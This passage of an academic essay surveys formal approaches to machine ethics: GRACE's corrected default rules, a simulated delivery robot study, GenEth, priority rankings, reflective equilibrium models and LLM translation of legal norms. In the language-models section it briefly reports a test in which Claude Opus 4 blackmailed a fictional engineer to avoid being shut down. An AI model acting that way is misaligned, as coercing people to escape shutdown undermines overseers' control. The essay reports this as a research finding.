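The next message is the same except that the patient adds a request not to intervene. All three rules are now triggered. Report defeats Privacy, but nothing ranks Report against Wishes, because Wishes played no part in the case that the advisor corrected. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or leaving the patient alone, and the decision-making module chooses between them. In the example it chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. It could equally have done nothing, in which case the advisor would have had to object again.

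The published definitions also allow some unintended actions, because the guard accepts an action if it fits *some* permitted type. That is right when the types are alternatives, but not when several duties apply together. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to talk about their family. Privacy and Wishes are both binding, yet a reply that avoids the family but reveals the address fits one of the permitted types. The moral module could prevent this by passing on one combined type for each stable set of rules.

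The other problem is harder to fix. In the case of the patient who asks for no intervention, Report defeats Privacy even if the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing. The assistant then has no duty to keep the patient's location secret, and could pass it to an advertiser. Letting a rule defeat others only if the agent acts on it would fix this case but break the first example, where acting on Promise alone would be stable and you could leave Max in the canal.

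### A robot on a narrow bridge

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with scenarios and report no experiment, but an earlier version has results. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed correcting a reinforcement-learning agent's reasons case by case. Dargasz (2025) built such an agent and tested it in a simulation in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

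The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. One person is walking across the bridge, and the agent may bump into them and push them into the river. Another wanders along the shore and may fall in. Separate neural networks learned to deliver the package, to rescue people and to predict which moves would push somebody. A simulated judge then gave feedback for 100 episodes. From this feedback the agent learned that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, that a person in the water is a reason to rescue them, and that rescuing has priority.

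For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines delivery, rescue and not pushing into a single reward. Each agent then went through 1,000 test episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
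| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reward-trained agent made more rescues because it had learned where the person would fall in and waited there. The reason-based agent often delivered its package before anyone fell in, so its lower number of rescues is not a failure.

The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its two duties in exactly 44 cases, and these account for its 44 pushes. In each case it hurried to the rescue, as the judge had taught it. The reward-trained agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

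Dargasz defends the priority by assuming that the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push somebody in, which arguably makes it reasonable to put rescue first. In further tests, every episode began with the two duties in conflict, and half of collisions pushed the person into the water. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people into the water over 1,000 episodes and made 761 rescues. At 30%, it pushed in 450 and made only 413 rescues. The rules stayed the same because they take no account of probabilities, and Dargasz admits that the last result may make people resent the priority. The miners example in the section on responsibility presented the same difficulty, since the best choice there depended on how likely each outcome was.

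Correct rules did not guarantee the behaviour the judge expected, either. The judge objected whenever the agent stepped onto an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid actual pushes. The judge also required the agent to rescue whoever fell in first, but the agent went to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in. More feedback about reasons can't correct these mistakes, because the agent's reasons were already right.

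The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recover a small set of rules from objections, but not that objections from real people would lead it to a good set of rules.

### GenEth and the five ethicists

In 2014, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented GenEth, a program that learned ethical principles from cases on which ethicists agreed. The program received the ethicists' verdicts but not their reasons.

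An ethicist scores each action in whole numbers by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. A case consists of two actions and a verdict on which is better. Suppose that rescuing Max scores −1 for keeping promises and +2 for preventing harm, while meeting Emma scores +1 and −2. Subtracting Emma's scores from Max's gives −2 for keeping promises and +4 for preventing harm, and subtracting the other way gives +2 and −4.

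The learned principle is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for each difference, and one action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with a clause that accepts everything, raises the minimums until the clause accepts no wrong verdict, and adds more clauses until the principle accepts every right one. Here, raising the minimum for preventing harm from −4 to −3 would be enough to accept the rescue and reject lunch, but it would also accept actions only slightly less harmful than abandoning Max. The program needs further cases to rule those out.

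The Andersons tested the results by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, who gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because more than half of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist.

### One lie or ten thousand medical records

*Formal Raising* starts from ethical properties that designers list in advance, each with a priority. In its example, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. A short program compares any two actions by finding the highest priority level at which they violate different numbers of properties, and ranks higher the action with fewer violations at that level. Designers can also mark a property as hard,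 as the example does for non-discrimination. The program then rejects any action that violates it if there is an alternative that violates no hard property.

If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth would endanger a life and lying would violate truthfulness. The two actions differ at level 100, so the program ranks lying as the better action. It needs no exception to the rule against lying, and its output still records the lie as a violation.

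The same list settles the case that GRACE left open. Reporting the patient's plan violates privacy and perhaps autonomy, but leaving the patient alone endangers a life, so the program would report the plan. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program marks the case as undecided, and a human may then choose an action or add a property. The designers want to use both verdicts and undecided cases to train a model, not only to filter what it does afterwards.

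A strict ranking like this cannot let many lesser wrongs outweigh a greater one. Suppose a thief has a hospital's disc containing ten thousand patient records, and asks an assistant whether it holds any. If the assistant says yes, the thief will publish them, and if it stays silent, he will guess that they are there. If it lies, he will throw the disc away. If publication would embarrass the patients without seriously harming them, telling the truth violates privacy and lying violates truthfulness. Truthfulness ranks higher, so the program tells the truth. It would do the same for ten million records, partly because it registers only *whether* an action violates privacy. But counting the records would not change the result, because truthfulness, at level 50, settles the comparison before the program reaches privacy, at level 40.

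Adding up the numbers instead would make two violations of privacy, at 40 each, outweigh one lie, at 50, but it would also make four broken commitments, at 30 each, outweigh a human life. *Formal Raising* warns that its priorities indicate only an order, and mentions weights and partial orders as possible refinements.

Horty's priorities have a similar limitation. In an example from Nair and Horty, Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He wouldn't go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. If the inconvenience has priority over each of these reasons separately, it defeats both and he stays at home. We could add a rule for the two aunts together and rank it above the inconvenience, but it would be strange if this rule had nothing to do with the separate rules for each aunt. We also can't assume that reasons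 always add up, since two symptoms may each be a reason to give a drug but together indicate a disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how reasons combine.

This matters for rescue robots such as the simulated vehicle in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo 2026), whose user has told it to rescue John. It could pick up Sheila on the way, but then it would be too late for John. Some of the paper's agents turn aside for Sheila, while the "dutiful" one continues to John because it has a commitment to him. In Horty's logic, with Rescue ranked above Promise, the two rescues are unranked relative to each other, and the promise cannot break the tie because the reason to rescue Sheila defeats it. The ranking in *Formal Raising* does break the tie. Either choice abandons one person, so the actions are equal at level 100, but abandoning John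 also breaks a commitment, which counts at level 30, so the ranking favours rescuing him.

### When laughter counts against a joke

GRACE and *Formal Raising* both need general rules, and some philosophers doubt that morality has any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, generalists hold that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. Particularists think a morally sensitive person can do without them.

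The British philosopher W. D. Ross held a position in between. He believed in general principles about what counts for or against an action, such as that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports that he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what one ought to do overall. Default rules suit this view well. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, also questions the general principles about what counts for or against an action.

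Dancy's argument starts from holism, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an action in one context and a reason against it in another. The fact that people will laugh is normally a reason to tell a joke, but if they would be laughing at a child they have been bullying, the laughter makes telling it worse. It seems to follow that no fixed rule can state whether laughter is a reason for or against telling a joke.

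Horty's reply is that fixed rules can produce exactly this behaviour, if they include exclusions:

- If people would laugh, tell the joke.
- If they would be laughing at somebody's humiliation, exclude the rule above.
- If they would be laughing at somebody's humiliation, don't tell it.

Among friends, only the first of these rules is triggered, and the laughter is a reason to tell the joke. In front of the bullied child, that rule no longer applies, and the laughter is part of a reason not to tell it. The same rules can therefore make laughter count for telling the joke in one case and against it in another, so holism does not by itself imply that there are no general principles.

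I find this convincing as a reply to the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish the list of rules. Jahn and colleagues expect the basic reasons to stay the same between settings, with new settings adding only new ways to defeat them. GRACE also doesn't need a complete list in advance, since the advisor can add to it. But every correction also applies to cases other than the one that prompted it. The Report rule covers any foreseeable harm, so it would also have the assistant report a patient who plans to go running on a sore knee. The advisor would have to object again and supply a rule about minor harms that takes priority over Report. A particularist could say that the rules are only a record of the advisor's moral thinking.

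GRACE's rules, as published, also have priorities but no exclusions. If a patient is too confused to know what they want, their wishes may carry no weight on any subject. To represent this with priorities alone, the advisor would need a stronger reason against each wish.

Particularism faces objections too. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that some reasons seem to always count the same way. If an action makes an animal suffer, for example, that always counts against it. He adds that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. Laughter may matter only because of the enjoyment or humiliation behind it, and those might count the same way more consistently. Another objection is that if anything can be a reason in the right context, cruelty is no more special in morality than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists answer that cruelty is a reason by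 default and shoelace colour is not, but *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or don't solve the problem.

### When the advisors disagree

The GRACE example has one advisor, who is right. Suppose instead that one advisor thinks the assistant should have reported the danger, and another thinks it should have protected the patient's location. Applying the update rule to both judgements would put Report above Privacy and Privacy above Report, which a priority ordering does not allow.

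A majority vote may not produce a consistent ranking, even when each advisor's ranking is consistent. Suppose one advisor ranks safety first, then wishes, then privacy. A second ranks wishes first, then privacy, then safety, and a third ranks privacy first, then safety, then wishes. Two of the three put safety above wishes, two put wishes above privacy, and two put privacy above safety, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

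GenEth avoided the problem by learning only from cases on which ethicists agreed, which leaves out many of the cases where people most want guidance. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) argues that language models may reach the same moral judgements as people on different grounds, and the same can be true of two advisors. One may want the assistant to report the patient because a life is in danger, and another because the law requires a report. Their verdicts would differ in a country without such a law. Advisors to GRACE give a reason as well as a verdict, so the first correction would reveal this difference.

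*Position* (2026) recommends that people who build tests of moral reasoning consult experts from several ethical traditions, including consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics. This makes it less likely that one school's assumptions go unnoticed, but it will also produce more disagreement. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) measures how ethical a system is only relative to a chosen moral standard, and counts a standard as acceptable in theory if one can defend it within a seriously discussed moral theory. Many incompatible standards meet that condition, so somebody still has to choose among them.

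The advisors could also leave the contested priority open. GRACE's decision-making module then picks whichever permitted option suits its task, so when experts disagree, the agent is free to choose. *Formal Raising* can hand a case to a human, but only when two actions violate the same number of properties at every level. Even if half the experts would have put privacy above truthfulness, the program answers the thief without asking anyone. None of these systems lets the rules correct the advisor, although people who consider what their judgements imply sometimes change the judgement instead of the rule.

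## Reflective equilibrium as a formal procedure

Reflective equilibrium allows revision in both directions, so people can also revise their judgement about a case to fit a rule. As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea to explain what justifies rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and introduced it into ethics. On Goodman's account, we give up a rule if it licenses an inference we refuse to accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change.

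*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes a moral example from Rawls. It may seem plausible at first that whatever the majority wants is just, but this principle conflicts with the firm judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience, so the principle has to change. If the judgement were shaky and the principle well supported, the judgement would have to change instead.

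In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels called this the narrow version. His wide version adds background theories, such as those from psychology or economics, which can count against a judgement or a principle. Suppose people approve of an operation when told that 90 of 100 patients survive it, but not when told that 10 of 100 die. Research on how wording affects people gives them a reason to distrust both reactions until they have reconsidered. Daniels required the evidence for a background theory to be largely independent of the moral judgements it is used to test, since otherwise the test would be circular.

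### Three measures and two steps

Critics have long complained that all this is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. It has four components:

- A pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations.
- A fixed set of valid arguments that link these sentences.
- The agent's commitments, which are the sentences she accepts. They may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain less obvious contradictions.
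- A theory, which is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called principles. Its content is everything that follows from it by the arguments.

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess the commitments and the theory:

account = 1 − (D/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/size of content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. D measures the mismatch between theory and commitments. It increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view. L is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. Because of the squares, the penalty is very small for a small mismatch and large for a large one.

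The overall score Z is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use these weights:

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The procedure alternates between two steps. The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z. She then keeps the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. When several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops eventually, because every change increases Z and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

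The result is a *full* reflective equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z, and the commitments are exactly the content of the theory.

### A run with seven sentences

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with bare letters. The following sentences fit the logical pattern of their example:

| | Sentence | Given s1 | Given s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | People must keep every promise. | true | false |
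| s2 | People must never choose an option if another would do more good. | false | true |
| s3 | Ann must keep a promise to a friend who has died, although it makes no difference to anyone. | true | open |
| s4 | Ann must return the car at noon as promised, although keeping it would do slightly more good. | true | false |
| s5 | Ann must return the car at noon as promised when that also does the most good. | true | true |
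| s6 | You must miss lunch with Emma to rescue Max. | false | true |
| s7 | You must rescue a drowning stranger, although you never promised to. | open | true |

The agent starts with s3 to s7, which many people would accept. Neither general principle implies all five.

| Step | Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revise theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
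| 2. Revise commitments | s2, s3 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3. Revise theory | s2 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s2 | ¬s1, s2, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 1, s2 on its own would score only 0.952, because it leaves s3 unexplained and contradicts s4. Adding s3 as a second principle makes the theory somewhat less systematic but improves the fit. In step 2 the agent accepts everything the theory implies, so she reverses her view of s4. The theory now fits so well that a small mismatch hardly matters, so in step 3 she drops s3 as a principle. In step 4 she drops it as a commitment too. A third round changes nothing, and the result is a full equilibrium in which she is a consequentialist with no view about promises to the dead.

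The agent could have reached a very different result. In step 1, the theory consisting of s1 and s7 has the same score as the one she picked, and the model chooses between them at random. If it picks s1 and s7, the same steps lead to s1 alone. The agent then denies that you must miss lunch to rescue Max, and her final score is again 0.992.

Hardly anyone would call these two outcomes equally reasonable. One reason for the tie is that the model counts all commitments equally, whereas most people are far more certain about Max than about promises to the dead. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. A higher weight on s6 would break the tie in favour of s2.

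The other reason is that the procedure can only select principles from a fixed pool. The principle "save a life if you can, and otherwise keep your promises" implies all five of the original judgements, but it is not in the pool.

### Whether different starting points converge

Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure on the same seven sentences, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of the runs it reached the highest possible Z, and 75% of those results were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

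Later simulations of the model, with randomly generated arguments, compared pairs of agents with different starting commitments. When each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, both reached the same one in about 27% of pairs. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. For a typical set of arguments, 870 starting points led to only 22 different equilibria. But across all starting points, every sentence in the pool appeared in some full equilibrium, and so did its negation.

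*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a rival model that shows why agents can diverge even from the same starting point. The agents consider one case at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose two people want to know which promises are binding, and consider whether a promise was free, informed, clear and in writing. Both take a free, informed, clear, spoken promise as their central case and allow one difference. They then consider a promise that was informed, clear and in writing but made under pressure, and both feel that it is binding. Their principle excludes it because it differs from the central case in two features.

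One person changes the central case to a free, written promise, and the other changes it to a spoken promise under pressure. Either change is enough to include the new case. But if the next promise is free, clear, written and uninformed, only the first person's principle includes it. They could also have relaxed the limit, ignored the feeling or postponed the case.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten such agents. When the agents started with different principles, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. When they started with the same principle, they still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition can require another choice like the one above. The groups converged well only if the agents also shared things like the order of the cases and a ranking of the features. The test is strict, because two agents who disagree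 about a single case count as having reached different equilibria. The agents also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would help a great deal, and point to courts, where each decision limits later ones.

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium accept that there may be several equilibria and think this is no worse than reasonable disagreement in science. Brophy suggests comparing equilibria by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. That helps when one equilibrium scores better than the others, but the two outcomes about Max and Emma have identical scores. A philosopher can accept this tie, but a program that has to act on one of the outcomes needs a further criterion for choosing between them.

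### The weights

In step 4 of the run, dropping s3 gained 0.0071 in weighted account and lost 0.0061 in weighted faithfulness. If the weights had been 0.30 for account and 0.15 for faithfulness, the agent would have kept her judgement about promises to the dead, and the process would have stopped with a commitment her theory did not explain. Moral philosophers disagree about how much a firm conviction should count against a neat theory, and in this run the answer depends on the second decimal place of the weights.

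The outcome depends on the formulas as well as the weights. If we remove the squares from the three measures, the agent drops s3 even with the new weights. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about which version performs best. Their appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that in the versions without squares, every combination with the highest possible score is a full equilibrium if account has more weight than faithfulness. A modeller who chooses such weights for those versions therefore rules out in advance that any isolated conviction will survive in the best outcome.

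Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to set the weights: fix them as part of the method, let them depend on the topic, or leave them to the agent. For the first, they suggest choosing the values whose results best match what proponents of the method expect. That amounts to adjusting a theory to judgements about cases, so the definition of reflective equilibrium would itself rely on reflective equilibrium.

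The best reply to the objection is that people who use the method informally make the same choices without stating them. For example, critics have called the method too conservative, and in the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. A modeller can also check how much a result depends on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights lead to the same run without random choices, so does every mixture of them. A modeller can therefore test a few extreme settings and, if they meet this condition, know that every setting in between gives the same result. A conclusion that holds across a wide range of weights depends less on the modeller's choice, although somebody still has to decide which range is reasonable.

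### Prejudices that fit together

An older objection, which Brophy traces to R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, is that the method may only make existing biases more coherent. The formal model illustrates this problem because its scores depend only on how sentences are connected, not on what they are about. For example, a landlord has consistent and well-connected commitments if they think that tenants from one ethnic group are unreliable, that unreliable tenants should pay a larger deposit, and that these tenants should therefore pay more.

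Defenders have two main replies. The first is that not every opinion counts as a considered judgement. The landlord stands to gain from the larger deposits, so Rawls's conditions would exclude his view from the start. The second relies on background theories. If payment records show no difference between the groups, the landlord's first belief conflicts with the evidence. Beisbart and colleagues' model is narrow, but they explain how to include such theories, either by adding the arguments that are valid given the theory or by adding a fixed theory that the agent may not contradict. This falls short of Daniels's wide reflective equilibrium, in which the background theories can also be revised.

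These replies work against prejudices that rest on self-interest or false factual beliefs, but not against someone who cares less about one group and has nothing to gain from it. No payment record contradicts that attitude. Only his other moral commitments can, such as the view that everyone's hardship matters equally, and he may have none that do. In that case the objection succeeds, and an equilibrium shows only that someone's views fit together. But a method that starts from fixed first principles has a similar problem, because a prejudiced person can choose prejudiced principles.

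A similar danger arises in law. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), which also aims at reflective equilibrium, quotes McCarty's description of hard cases, in which a lawyer or judge constructs a theory of the disputed rules that gives the desired result, then tries to persuade others that it is better than the opponent's theory. This is advocacy rather than a search for equilibrium if the desired result is never open to revision.

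### Formalising a concept

The same procedure applies to formalisation itself, where people can revise either a formula or their judgement about its consequences. Logicians revised the formula in response to the puzzles about broken duties, whereas those who defend the inference in Ross's puzzle about the letter have revised their judgement.

The three measures have rough counterparts here. The commitments are judgements about which arguments are correct. In Peregrin and Svoboda's terms, a formula that contradicts a commitment is unreliable, and one that fails to account for a commitment lacks ambition. Systematicity resembles Carnap's requirement of simplicity, and faithfulness resembles his requirement of similarity to the original concept.

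Beisbart and colleagues fix the valid arguments before the process starts, but in formalisation the logic itself is often in dispute. The pool would therefore have to contain sentences *about* arguments, such as "the inference from posting the letter to posting or burning it is correct", and a prover would have to check which of these each candidate logic supports.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller developed a method of this kind, called computational hermeneutics. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and the name refers to the circle in which we understand a text through its parts and each part through the whole. An interpreter starts with a rough formalisation of an argument and assumes, out of charity, that its author reasoned correctly. If the formal version is invalid, the interpreter looks for a better formula or an unstated premise. The program checks whether the conclusion follows,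 whether the premises are consistent, whether the argument is circular and whether any premise is unnecessary. The last check would have found the problem in the proof of Gewirth's principle. When there are several arguments, the formalisations must also preserve the relations of support and attack between them.

Formulas that prove useful across many rounds become *meaning postulates*, which state how the concepts relate. The rest remain premises that an opponent could deny. There is no sharp line between the two, and the interpreter may later demote a postulate to a premise.

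Their worked example is an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Its premises include the following:

- Some abstract beings, such as numbers, exist necessarily.
- All abstract beings depend on something else for their existence.
- Whatever depends on other beings depends on some independent being.
- The existence of a dependent being needs an explanation, and only something it depends on can provide one.
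- No contingent being can explain the existence of a necessary one.

Lowe concludes that a necessary, concrete (meaning not abstract) being exists. In the first formalisation, the provers derived several intermediate steps, but the model finder Nitpick found a counterexample to the conclusion with three individuals and two possible worlds. For instance, the premises allow necessary abstract beings to explain one another while the concrete beings they depend on exist only contingently.

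Fuenmayor and Benzmüller made seven series of revisions to the argument. It became valid after the second, but they continued until it was also simpler and philosophically more satisfying. They started with S5, a strong logic of necessity, and ended with a weaker one called KB, so the final proof assumes less about what is possible.

People, rather than the program, decided that the seventh version was good enough and thought of any missing premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the outcome a reflective equilibrium, but cautiously, because they want an exact criterion for when to stop and were still working on one. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, the link to the initial commitments limits how far the agent's views can drift. Computational hermeneutics has no corresponding measure, so a series of small, sensible revisions could lead to a valid argument that Lowe would not recognise as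 his own.

### Language models

Brophy proposes viewing the alignment of language models as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. Developers start with a mass of human text that contains conflicting moral views. They filter it, have people rate the model's answers, state general principles and test the results, then repeat the process. Brophy thinks this looks much more like adjusting judgements and principles to each other than like deriving behaviour from axioms.

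The analogy between reflective equilibrium and Constitutional AI, a method developed by the company Anthropic, is weakest on the most important point, the revision of principles. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, but Brophy points out that training does not change these principles. In terms of the formal model, the method repeats the step that revises commitments and leaves out the step that revises the theory. Developers can rewrite the principles between models, but Brophy wants the method to explicitly include revision in both directions.

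Brophy offers wide reflective equilibrium as a heuristic, and running it as a procedure would require several further decisions. One is whether to use the commitments of the developers, of the people who rate answers, or of the model. If the model's commitments are used, it is unclear how to identify them. Brophy mentions a test in May 2025 in which the model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. A model may reject blackmail when asked about it and still commit it in a simulation, and the measure of account gives different results depending on whether the model's answer or its behaviour counts as its commitment.

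Someone would also have to choose the sentences, the arguments that link them, and the weights. Computation is another problem, because Beisbart and colleagues' program checks every possible set of commitments at each revision. Seven sentences that the agent can accept, reject or leave open give 2,187 sets, and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A language model answers questions about far more than a hundred moral issues.

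## Translating norms into logic with language models

People wrote almost all the formulas in the earlier sections by hand, which is slow work. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day. A prover needs formulas, so it cannot use a law or a hospital's code of conduct until someone has translated the text's ordinary sentences, with their exceptions and vague terms. Researchers therefore try to use language models for the translation, which they call autoformalisation. The models produce formulas quickly, but it is hard to tell whether a formula means the same as the original rule.

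### An undressed user and the word "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss a rule for a robot in a nursing home. If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed. Let a stand for "the user asks", d for "the user is dressed" and o for "the robot ought to open the curtains". Two formulas look plausible:

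- (a ∧ d) → o. If the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains.
- a → (o ↔ d). If the user asks, the robot ought to open the curtains if the user is dressed, and only then.

The second reading, which Troquard and colleagues call extremely tempting, is wrong because "unless" only specifies what holds when the exception is absent. Someone can say "Ann will come to dinner unless she has to work, and if she has to work, she may still come for dessert" without contradicting herself. So the first half of the sentence can't imply that Ann stays away if she has to work.

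The two formulas are equivalent when the user is dressed. When the user is undressed, the first doesn't settle whether the robot ought to open the curtains, while the second implies that it has no obligation to. The difference matters because the full rule also covers undressed users. The robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. If h stands for "the user is highly distressed", this exception is (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h) → o.

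Suppose an undressed and highly distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains. Under the first formula, the robot ought to open them. Under the second, it both ought to open them and does not have to, and any obligation follows from this contradiction, as in the case of Peter's data.

A consistency check on the rules alone would miss the mistake, because the second formula and the distress clause are both true if nobody asks for anything, so a model finder would find a model. Together they imply that no undressed, distressed user ever asks, so the contradiction appears only when such a user asks.

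### Settling the ambiguities first

Troquard and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving interpretation to people. Philosophers, lawyers and experts in the field first agree on rules with a fixed pattern: "if … then …, unless … in which case …". They then remove ambiguous words. The original curtain rule, for example, uses "tells" both for the user's request and for the robot's explanation, so the researchers replace it with "asks" and "says". After that, a mechanical procedure turns each rule into classical logic:

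(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here n means that the robot ought not to open the curtains, and s means that it ought to explain why. The procedure can't misread "unless", because people have given the word a single fixed meaning for all rules. Deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case, but ordinary solvers can handle examples like this one.

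The letter h does not define when somebody counts as *highly* distressed, so a designer still has to decide what the robot's sensors should report. The letters o and n are also unrelated in classical logic, so if one rule required open curtains and another required closed ones, a prover would find no contradiction unless somebody had added ¬(o ∧ n). SDL rules out such a conflict automatically.

The published Prolog version differs from the formula when information is missing. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and any statement that does not follow from them is treated as false. If a sensor fails to report whether the user is dressed, the program treats the user as undressed, while the classical formula yields no conclusion.

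*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), on turning traffic rules into Prolog, notes that language models often produce incomplete logic unless people first simplify or restructure the text.

### Closing a customer's complaint

Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of an Australian code on how telecoms companies handle complaints. The target was defeasible deontic logic, in which each rule makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted under certain conditions. As with Horty's default rules, a rule can lose to a conflicting rule that ranks higher. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. Leaving out those clauses, we get:

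- r1: complaint ⇒ [O] ¬close
- r2: complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close

Unless r2 outranks r1, the two rules block each other when the customer consents, and neither the duty nor the permission follows. Horner and colleagues left rankings out of the test because few occurred in their material. The models therefore had to translate the rules, but not the ranking that makes one rule an exception to another.

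The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 short passages for which experts had written 52 rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages had the best balance between getting its rules right and finding the experts' rules. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. Those matches covered 69% of the experts' rules. Every term in the comparison was correctly labelled as an obligation, permission or prohibition.

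The models were worse at making rules fit together. The experts used one term for "resolvable within 15 days", while the models made up several variants with the same meaning. A prover treats these variants as unrelated, so a rule that establishes one cannot trigger a rule that depends on another. The models also made the permission to close a complaint depend on compliance with clause 8.2.1(c), but wrote no rule that could establish that compliance.

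The experts' version is only one interpretation. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when the comparison considered only meaning. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The model's 69% is higher than these figures, but it had trained on the experts' own work.

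### Contracts and unstated assumptions

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) paired each of a set of clauses from real non-disclosure agreements with a statement that might follow from it, contradict it or do neither. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the clause doesn't guarantee that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 pairs by this strict standard, 71 changed from "follows" to "neither". The task is hard for people as well, and two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

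The researchers then compared three methods on an extended set of 610 pairs. The model could answer directly. It could translate the texts into first-order logic and then report what a solver would conclude. Or the researchers could run the solver, Z3, on the translation themselves. The scores were:

| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the result | Z3 gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
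| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neither" would score 48%.

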